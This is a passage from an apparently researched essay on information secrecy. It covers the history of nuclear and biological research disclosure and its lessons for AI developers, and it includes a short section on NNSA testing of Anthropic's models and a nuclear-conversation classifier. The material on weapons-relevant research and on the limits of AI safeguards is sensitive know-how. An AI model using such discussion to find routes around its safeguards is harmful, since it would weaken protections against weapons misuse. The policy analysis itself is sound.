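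Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and repeated the calculations. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus absorbs a neutron as an area, here in millibarns, and a smaller number means a better moderator. They could not measure this directly. They measured how far neutrons travelled through a block of graphite before something absorbed them, and then calculated the absorption as

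σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where *L* is the distance, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σₛ is the chance that carbon scatters a neutron instead of absorbing it. Both Fermi and Bothe took their value for scattering from the same 1935 measurement, and it was about a fifth too low. A scattering value that is too low makes the absorption come out too high, so wartime physicists on both sides underrated their graphite.

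| Material | Absorption as calculated in wartime (millibarns) | Corrected by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from very pure coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, purified further by heat | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe); 3.0, later 4.9 (Fermi's group) | 3.2 |

After correction, the German graphite is still by far the worst. The reason is boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms, with a trace of cadmium, more than doubled the graphite's absorption. Bothe burned some of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, but much of the boron escapes during burning, by a process nobody fully understood until the 1950s. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by the result.

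Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was probably close to correct by luck. It is near the right value for pure carbon, but Fermi had measured commercial graphite, which absorbs considerably more neutrons, and flaws in the method seem to have hidden the difference. Even with this figure, the Americans were not sure about graphite. In 1941 Szilard was still worried about boron and thought heavy water or beryllium looked more promising.

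Petroleum coke from Pennsylvania with unusually little boron in it saved the graphite reactor. Graphite made from it brought a test pile close to a chain reaction in May 1942. The government then gave the project the highest production priority, and a large manufacturer raised its furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C to drive off other impurities. Fermi's reactor ran in December. Siemens had used imported American coke until January 1940. After that, Germany was so short of coke of any kind that its steel industry could not get enough.

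German physicists also knew about the boron. Joos, one of the men who had written to their government in 1939, warned in March 1940 that it was the most dangerous impurity. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle found it in the type of graphite Bothe had used. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged that boron had probably inflated Bothe's number, but rejected graphite anyway because purer material was practically impossible to produce. Park and colleagues therefore regard the choice of heavy water as a reasonable decision, not a blunder. However, a former Siemens factory director told the physicist Werner Heisenberg after the war that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes, if anyone had asked. But a reactor needs hundreds of tonnes of graphite, far more than a laboratory sample.

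A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Heisenberg had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns for carbon, and a published measurement of 3.0 from Fermi would have given Bothe a good reason to distrust the result of 7.5. German physicists might have looked for boron a few months earlier and might have asked Siemens for better graphite, but they would still have needed the coke. Ord adds that Soviet physicists correctly judged graphite's quality as a moderator and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. If so, the essential information was in print anyway and did not help the Germans.

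Szilard's withheld reactor calculations may have been the more valuable secret. By July 1939 he had realised that a reactor works best with lumps of uranium spaced regularly through the graphite. German physicists mostly tried layers, and did not test such a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures until 1943, when they learned of the lattice through espionage.

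The secrecy also hurt the Allies. British and exiled French scientists, too, thought carbon was a poor moderator until the Americans told them otherwise. And the German programme lagged for many reasons besides secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's longer study of Szilard for the institute, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany in expectation but may not have made much difference to the outcome.

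### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, so he knew how active the field had been. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

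Flyorov learned that a project existed but not how to build anything. Knowing that it existed was still very useful to a government that had to decide whether a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. He could infer this only because physicists had previously published so freely that the missing papers were noticeable.

Better censorship might not have prevented this. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but by then most American physicists had gone into war work and had little to submit. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving itself away. The Soviets also learned from a much smaller omission. The first edition of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. Officials deleted it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line,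 noticed the deletion, and learned which problem the Americans considered worth hiding.

### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's refusal ended the first attempt even though almost everyone else had agreed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is likely to happen whenever several people can each act alone. Suppose several groups have a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each group honestly tries to judge what would be best for everyone, but each may be mistaken. Only one group has to underestimate the danger and publish, so whether the result is published depends on the most optimistic group.

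If each of *N* groups independently has a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten groups and a 10% chance for each, the chance that all ten stay silent and the secret holds is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With two groups it would be 81%, and with twenty about 12%. For ten groups to have a 90% chance of keeping the secret, each one's chance of publishing would have to fall to about 1%.

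These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the secret would hold 90% of the time. Something like this happened in 1940, when the fall of France changed many physicists' minds at once. The model also assumes that everyone acts only for the common good, which was not true in 1939. French physicists wanted credit and funding as well as to prevent a disaster, and motives like these raise *p* for every group.

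Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less willing to act alone. They can talk to the others, accept a vote, or ask what it would mean if they were the only ones in favour. In March 1939, Fermi thought secrecy was absurd, but he accepted a vote and delayed his paper. Breit's committee went further by replacing many separate decisions with one, although only for American journals.

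*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects only irrational people, because a rational person would consider what the others' restraint implies. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational people could manage the problem without communicating. But a physicist who saw nothing in the journals about chain reactions could not tell whether others were holding back or had not thought of them. Asking would have risked a leak, because it meant describing the idea, as Szilard did in the letter to Joliot.

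### What carries over to AI

AI developers face several of the same difficulties. Only a few companies today can build the most capable models, much as only a few laboratories in early 1939 had the skill and equipment to detect the neutrons from fission. A small group is easier to coordinate, but the first pact failed even though the decisive measurements came from only two places, Paris and New York.

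The physicists were also rivals, and they disagreed about whether the danger was real. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. They were right about the bomb physicists then had in mind, which would have needed tonnes of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare uranium-235 or making plutonium, and within about a year others had worked out how to do both. Experts who dismiss a danger from AI may likewise be right about the route they have examined but have overlooked another.

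But most of the physicists who cooperated in 1940 feared the same enemy, Germany, and several of the leading ones had fled from it. By 1939 they had seen it invade Czechoslovakia, so they needed no persuading that the threat was real. AI companies have no enemy that all of them recognise. Aschenbrenner thinks American laboratories should see the Chinese government as their common enemy. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that describing AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world he fears more likely.

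The physicists also had no product to sell. A dated manuscript can protect a scientist's claim to a discovery for years, but it doesn't help a company that loses customers while it waits. The French team, which hoped to develop nuclear power, came closest to having a commercial interest, and it was the one that refused to withhold its results. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may fall behind competitors that do not, so he wants all the American laboratories to accept it together.

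## How well did nuclear secrecy imposed by law hold?

American physicists voluntarily sent their fission papers to Gregory Breit's committee in 1940, but in 1946 Congress made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret by law. Many of the secrets got out anyway. Soviet spies had already stolen the design of the plutonium bomb, and outsiders later worked out a good deal from published science. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, but not most of it.

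### The Smyth Report

The government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It is usually called the Smyth Report, after the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote it. Some people involved thought it would help the Soviet Union too much, and President Truman himself made the final decision to publish it.

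Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two reasons for publishing the report. The scientists who proposed it thought that citizens could not make sensible decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts. Smyth didn't expect the average citizen to understand a bomb, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted a clear limit on what the about 500,000 people who had worked on it could say. They could now talk about anything in the report, but they risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went further. Groves feared that many small leaks would otherwise destroy the secrecy altogether.

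Smyth's report could include only facts that were already known, fairly obvious, or of no real use in making a bomb. He therefore wrote at length about the basic physics that made a bomb possible, but little about the chemistry and engineering needed to manufacture one, including the chemistry of plutonium.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

The senators who drafted the first atomic energy law wanted to leave basic science free and control only "related technical information". *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) reports that they found the line too hard to draw. In early 1946, news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada also strengthened the case for strict control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category, "Restricted Data", that covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a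 chain reaction), and using that material to generate power. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled access to the data and could declassify it. The maximum penalty for disclosure was death.

Restricted Data is "born secret", which means that, unlike most classified information, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it. This is true even of information created outside the government. A physicist who works out a weapon design alone, from library books, has created Restricted Data and may not share it with anyone without authorization. Quist notes that the physicist might not even have the right to possess it.

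Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954, mainly because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share reactor technology with friendly countries. The new Act kept the Restricted Data category but made declassification easier. Officials could now release information if there was no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had required that release not "adversely affect" defence and security. They also had to keep reviewing what was still secret. Congress had assumed in 1946 that helping a country build reactors would help it build bombs. It now accepted that risk and relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting material to weapons.

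Officials have used their power over private research sparingly. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new nuclear information is restricted until they have reviewed it. But only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person produced, and they must do so in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

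Prosecutors rarely enforce nuclear secrecy laws in court, because a trial might reveal more than the leak did. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that prosecutors often bring charges under the Espionage Act even when a leak involves Restricted Data.

### The Philadelphia textbook

In the autumn of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show that there was no secret to keep. They had worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb, so they had no legal duty to stay silent. Each gave a seminar on part of the subject, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report. In early 1946 they turned their notes into a textbook and sent it to the publisher McGraw-Hill.

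*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how a group led by William Stephens wrote a chapter describing, in simplified form, the principle of the Nagasaki bomb, which the Smyth Report had left out. Officials guarded this principle so closely that they avoided even the word "implosion". When one official accused the group of having seen secret reports, Stephens answered that the word was in Webster's dictionary.

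The publisher's reviewers had warned that parts of the book might be classified, and the authors agreed to show it to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recommended making no comment, because telling the authors which sentences to remove would confirm that those sentences were correct. But Groves insisted that the section on bomb design come out, and the authors gave in. By then they had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and notes, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients.

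The book finally appeared in late 1948 without the section, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1951 the government declassified implosion so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were on trial for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union.

The Philadelphia scientists had shown that outsiders could guess a closely guarded idea within months of the war's end. But they had only described the idea in a paragraph, without a working design, and they could not be sure they were right until officials objected. At Los Alamos, turning the same idea into a weapon had occupied a large part of the laboratory.

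### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore, an American weapons laboratory in California, ran an experiment to see how much further outsiders could get. By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and officials worried about which unknown "Nth country" might be next. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the experiment, which began in the spring of 1964. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

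The three had to avoid all classified information, although the law treated whatever they designed as secret. They could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that an idea was right. One officer had suspected that the Philadelphia scientists picked up information from such reactions while chatting with physicists who had worked at Los Alamos.

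Livermore expected the project to last a year. It took three years and about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden had their final design in late 1966 and put it through a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, later told them that it would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts questioned the pair's confidence. The laboratory's critique of the design is still mostly secret.

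The experiment was strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a bomb design from a determined government. Dobson and his colleagues knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists had not known, and they could read twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors. But Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

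They also only had to produce a design. The laboratory assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium. According to an estimate in one appendix, the plutonium plant would cost $60 million to build (more than half a billion dollars today) and about $10 million a year to run, and it would need several hundred workers.

Making the weapon would also have required tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn mostly by practice and from one another. A weapons programme needs people skilled with electronics and explosives, and experienced colleagues who can recognise a bad design. Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment could not measure how much harder, because nobody had to make the parts.

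### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the antinuclear activist Howard Morland wrote an article for the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He drew on public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that government secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The Department of Energy, which had inherited authority over Restricted Data, asked a court to stop publication.

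The two sides disagreed about whether the article contained a secret. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, which the magazine published that year, quotes from the sworn statements. One expert thought the article would save a country substantial time and resources. Another thought a reader could work out everything in it from well-known physics.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government on 28 March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. Warren also mentioned that French physicists working on chain reactions in the late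 1930s had overlooked a step that now seems elementary, and that nobody else noticed for about a year. He reasoned that a wrongful ban on publication could be corrected later, unlike a nuclear war.

The magazine appealed. The appeal judges seemed to doubt that an article drawn from readily available information could be secret, but they never ruled. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published essentially the same information. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, Morland's article appeared that November, eight months after Warren first blocked it.

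No other court has directly tested the born-secret rule against a publisher, so nobody knows whether one would uphold it. The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and confirmed that it was worth reading, which was the danger Bradbury had foreseen in 1946. Only India and North Korea have since said that they tested hydrogen bombs, so publication did not set off the rush that the government feared, though it may have saved somebody time.

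### Spies and centrifuges

The most damaging leaks came from people who had worked on the secret projects. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union range from one to three years. Even with the design, the Soviet government took four years to build the bomb, and it spent much of that time finding uranium and building a reactor to make plutonium.

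The other serious leak concerned gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt one from memory at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. In the 1960s four American companies stopped their private centrifuge research at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, according to Quist, but engineers in Europe continued theirs.

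In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop European centrifuges. He took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Libya's case shows that documents are of little use by themselves. Libya bought centrifuge parts and received papers on weapon design, yet it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Pakistan, by contrast, had Khan's own experience, a large team of engineers, and a government that would pay for years of trial and error.

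### Why so few countries built the bomb

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. That did not happen, probably mainly because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, is so hard to make. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that obtaining it had been the hardest task of the Manhattan Project. The plants that produced it took more than four-fifths of the project's budget, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4%.

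Governments also control physical things better than knowledge, as Vermeer found. A country that wants plutonium, for example, needs uranium ore, a reactor and a chemical plant. Satellites can photograph the buildings, exporters can refuse to sell the equipment, and inspectors can measure how much material goes in and comes out. Since 1970 most countries have accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

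The secrecy of bomb designs may have mattered less than people assumed, because a country can work on the design while it produces the material, and it needs both before it can assemble a bomb. Suppose the design takes three years, as it did at Livermore, and the material takes ten, a number invented for illustration. A country given a finished design on the first day would save money and perhaps avoid mistakes, but it would still wait ten years for the material.

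The same calculation shows when secrecy is valuable. If the country buys or steals its material and *M* falls to one year, a finished design saves two years. A terrorist group with stolen uranium would be in this position. Selden worried about terrorists for decades after the experiment and thought that a group with a lot of resources and technical skill could build a weapon.

Secrecy about how to make the material can lengthen *M* itself. Centrifuge plants are smaller than older types of enrichment plant and use far less electricity, so they are easier to hide. Khan's leak therefore weakened the physical barrier, and it almost certainly did more harm than Morland's article. People who say that material was the real obstacle sometimes overlook that this obstacle depended partly on secrets.

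Warren's argument that time matters is also good, because a delay of two or three years can be enough for a government to fall, an alliance to form or a treaty to come into force. Even the scientists who campaigned against secrecy after the war conceded that it might slow a rival slightly, though they thought the harm to American science outweighed this. The slow spread of the bomb also had political causes. Japan, West Germany and Sweden all had the industry and the scientists to build one, and chose not to. Since secrecy, inspections and alliances all operated at once, nobody can say exactly how many years of delay each contributed. But the Soviet and Libyan cases both suggest that secrecy about design would have achieved little if the material had been cheap and easy to hide.

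### Could an AI model be born secret?

The Atomic Energy Act covers information regardless of who produces it, so it could apply to information that an AI model works out. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model which gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has only combined public sources. The government made the same argument about Morland, who had also drawn on public information.

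It is harder to say whether a model's weights would be secret. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might be born secret if users could retrieve restricted information from it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. The current regulations define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which seems broad enough to include a file of weights. But someone would have to show that the information was in the weights, and the Secretary of Energy or the deputy would have to make the decision in writing.

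To convict a developer, prosecutors would also have to prove an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or at least a reason to believe that the information would be used that way. Once Warren had decided that the article was dangerous, he more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to know. Zhang and Henderson think a court might treat AI companies similarly, especially those that have publicly warned that their models could help people build weapons. Prosecutors might therefore use a company's warnings as evidence against it.

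Mark and Scher consider a broader proposal, under which the government would classify AI research itself. They expect courts to treat this as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech in advance. Such a ban is lawful only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to actual hydrogen bombs, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. Mark and Scher think model weights have weaker protection than research papers, because weights instruct a machine rather than convey ideas between people. A court might therefore uphold a licence requirement for releasing dangerous models even though it would reject a ban on papers.

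For now, the US government and at least one developer cooperate voluntarily. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, had been testing Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, and the agency has since tested later models, as Anthropic's Marina Favaro told WIRED for *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

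In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency to build a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations or medicine. The company reported 96% accuracy in early tests. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was controlled but not classified, so engineers without security clearances could use it. This avoids part of Bradbury's problem, because the engineers can learn which questions are worrying without learning the answers.

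It is unclear how much danger the classifier prevents. WIRED describes nuclear weapons as a "solved problem" and points out that North Korea built them without a chatbot. Even with a perfect explanation from Claude, a user would still need plutonium. But the screening costs little compared with a plutonium plant, and it could matter if someone had already obtained material. Like Anthropic's other controls on its servers, it would offer no protection if someone obtained the model's weights.

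## What happened when biologists held back dangerous results?

American law has no equivalent of Restricted Data for biology. As *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains, the Reagan-era directive NSDD-189 leaves no option between open publication and classification. Most biologists work in open laboratories, where classifying a result afterwards is rarely practical, so authors and editors usually decide what to publish once the manuscript is finished. In four well-known disputes between 2005 and 2018, they published almost everything. The only detail a journal withheld was the genetic sequence of a toxin, and withholding it made a scientific mistake harder to correct.

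### Botulinum toxin in milk

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, wrote the milk paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed in 2005. They built a mathematical model of the milk supply and did no experiments. They calculated that poisoning a single tanker could deliver potentially lethal doses to about 568,000 people (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). They also suggested defences, such as locking tanks and trucks when not in use.

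Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withhold it. This surprised Wein. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, he had discussed the work with health department and White House officials the previous autumn, and had sent the paper to another health official, who never replied.

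McCook reports in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* that the delay lasted four weeks. During that time the Academy learned from officials that pasteurisation had improved since 2001, so an attack might do less harm than the model predicted. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, concluded that the paper contained no important information for terrorists that they could not already find on the web. Many food-protection guidelines were voluntary, and he hoped that publicity would get more companies to follow them. The journal put the paper online on 28 June without substantive changes.

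The health department still disagreed. Its spokesman pointed out that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences of an attack. This is a fair complaint, since people who publish a dangerous result rarely have to deal with the harm if someone misuses it. But the department had known about the work for months and objected only when the paper was about to appear. No such attack has followed, but this is only weak evidence that Alberts was right, since there would probably have been none anyway.

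### The bird flu papers

In *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, an editorial published with the milk paper, Alberts (2005) offered the paper as a case study to NSABB, the US biosecurity board, which held its first meeting that week. The board's hardest case came six years later and concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but most had caught it from birds, and it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

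Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press covered the story heavily. Fouchier had sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*. Ehrlich, a retired judge, recounts in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the health department then asked the board for advice.

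On 20 December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The members thought the benefits to medicine and to the monitoring of wild viruses did not justify the risk.

A month later, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause gave governments time to write rules for future experiments, but it did not settle what to do with the two papers.

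After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented more data at the meeting and then revised their papers. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

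NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority no longer thought that anyone could quickly misuse the results, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The members had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials spot threatening strains. They worried that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

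The minority thought that Fouchier's virus did appear to combine both properties, and that his paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. They doubted that wild viruses would evolve in the same way, and pointed out that existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. The two groups therefore disagreed about both how much the paper would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

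### Why the board could not share the details privately

The board had fewer options in March than it had assumed in December. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, officials told its members that redaction would trigger export controls and that sharing the full papers with selected readers was not feasible. American export rules generally exempt openly published basic research, but the exemption would not cover methods withheld from the papers, and sending those methods to a laboratory abroad might require a licence. A US agency that kept the full papers for approved readers would also have needed an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records.

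Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for getting the details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from health officials in countries where the virus was circulating, as well as from terrorists. Because restricted access was not available, the March vote is poor evidence that 12 of the 18 members would have preferred full publication to it.

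Export law nearly blocked ordinary publication too. In April the US government accepted the board's advice, but the Dutch government was still using export controls to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), a report from CIDRAP's infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's first recommendation therefore delayed publication of the details by about six months at most.

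There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, and it is just as hard to show that either has prevented an outbreak. The clearest effect was on later experiments. In March 2012 the US government began screening proposals for federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A year later it added a rule that officials could fund work to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals only if such a virus could also arise naturally. But Epstein notes that such policies, up to and including the 2024 policy, covered only government-funded research.

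### A toxin sequence kept secret

In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, from bacteria isolated from a baby with botulism. In their tests, none of the existing antitoxins neutralised it. They asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, which could have helped someone obtain the toxin. The journal normally required authors to publish sequences, but waived the rule because no antitoxin was available.

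Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had been redacted for security reasons. They welcomed the decision to withhold data on a new toxin as a sign that redaction was feasible, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*.

Withholding the sequence was feasible, but the authors had overestimated the toxin's danger. Other laboratories obtained the bacteria and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that existing antitoxins could neutralise it, results that were published in 2016. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the secrecy severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and made the risk harder to assess. The journal withheld the sequence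 because there was no known antitoxin, but the sequence would have helped scientists develop one.

The first team had some reason for alarm, because the toxin was unusually hard to neutralise, though antitoxins could still work against it. According to a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins are between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against this toxin than against the standard ones, depending on the antitoxin. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that one early test failed even with 595 parts of antitoxin to one of toxin, but a later combination of two antitoxins worked at ratios between 20 and 200 to one.

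When the new results came out, Paul Keim, who had helped write the article welcoming the redaction, said he still thought that scientists should reduce the risks of dual-use research, but that they also had a duty to let others work on countermeasures. He called it unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Crootof's pretext problem applies here too, because withholding a sequence for safety also holds competitors back.

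### The horsepox synthesis

On 19 January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans, Ryan Noyce and a colleague on how they had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, and scientists think it is extinct. But it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and the only official stocks of the virus are in Russia and the United States. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to make the smallpox virus.

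Nobody redacted the horsepox paper. Its funder, the American company Tonix, wanted to use horsepox as a smallpox vaccine and had announced the project in March 2017, ten months before publication.

Inglesby (2018) objected in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the horsepox paper made smallpox technically easier to make and that its benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. But Thiel (2018), who had edited the paper for *PLOS ONE*, argued in *Synthetic viruses* that it did not much change the chance of smallpox returning. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, thought the paper would mainly help people who already had experience in the field.

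Both sides could be right. Even if a paper raises the chance of a smallpox outbreak only slightly, that risk can outweigh the paper's benefits, because an outbreak could kill millions of people. If Koblentz is right about the vaccine, the paper had little benefit to offset the risk. Thiel's argument would justify publication only if the added risk were close to zero or the paper had some other substantial benefit.

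The critics also faced what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. To keep the method out of print, they would have had to persuade every suitable journal to refuse it, whereas the authors needed only one to accept. In October 2018, *PLOS Pathogens* ran four opposing commentaries on the paper, which Coyne (2018) introduced in *Horsepox*. This was a sensible way to hold the debate, but it also brought the paper to more readers' attention.

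### Why secrecy came too late

In all four cases, the public argument about secrecy began after the scientists had done the work. By then they would lose credit they had earned if they stayed silent, and other people had often read the manuscript or heard the result. Ehrlich thinks the H5N1 studies should have raised concerns long before anyone wrote them up, because they clearly fell within categories of risky experiment that an official report had listed in 2004.

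Lewis and colleagues think secrecy is especially harmful when it comes late. A public dispute about whether to release a result is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it also rewards scientists who want publicity. Flyorov noticed the physicists' secrecy because their papers had stopped appearing in journals, whereas anyone who read a newspaper in late 2011 knew that two laboratories had made bird flu more contagious and that the US government wanted to keep the methods secret. Even a general warning can backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, al-Qaeda started its biological weapons programme because American officials had said they were worried about bioterrorism.

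Closed meetings do not solve the problem. When the board discussed the H5N1 papers in private, people who had not read them speculated about them. Some of the leaks were inaccurate, but members could not correct them because they had sworn to keep the discussions confidential.

Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting which projects will produce dangerous information before anyone starts them. They say scientists should then estimate how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way puts the bad ones at the greatest disadvantage. As in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the right choice depends on who the bad actors are, and even an easy result can be worth hiding if most bad actors would never have found it.

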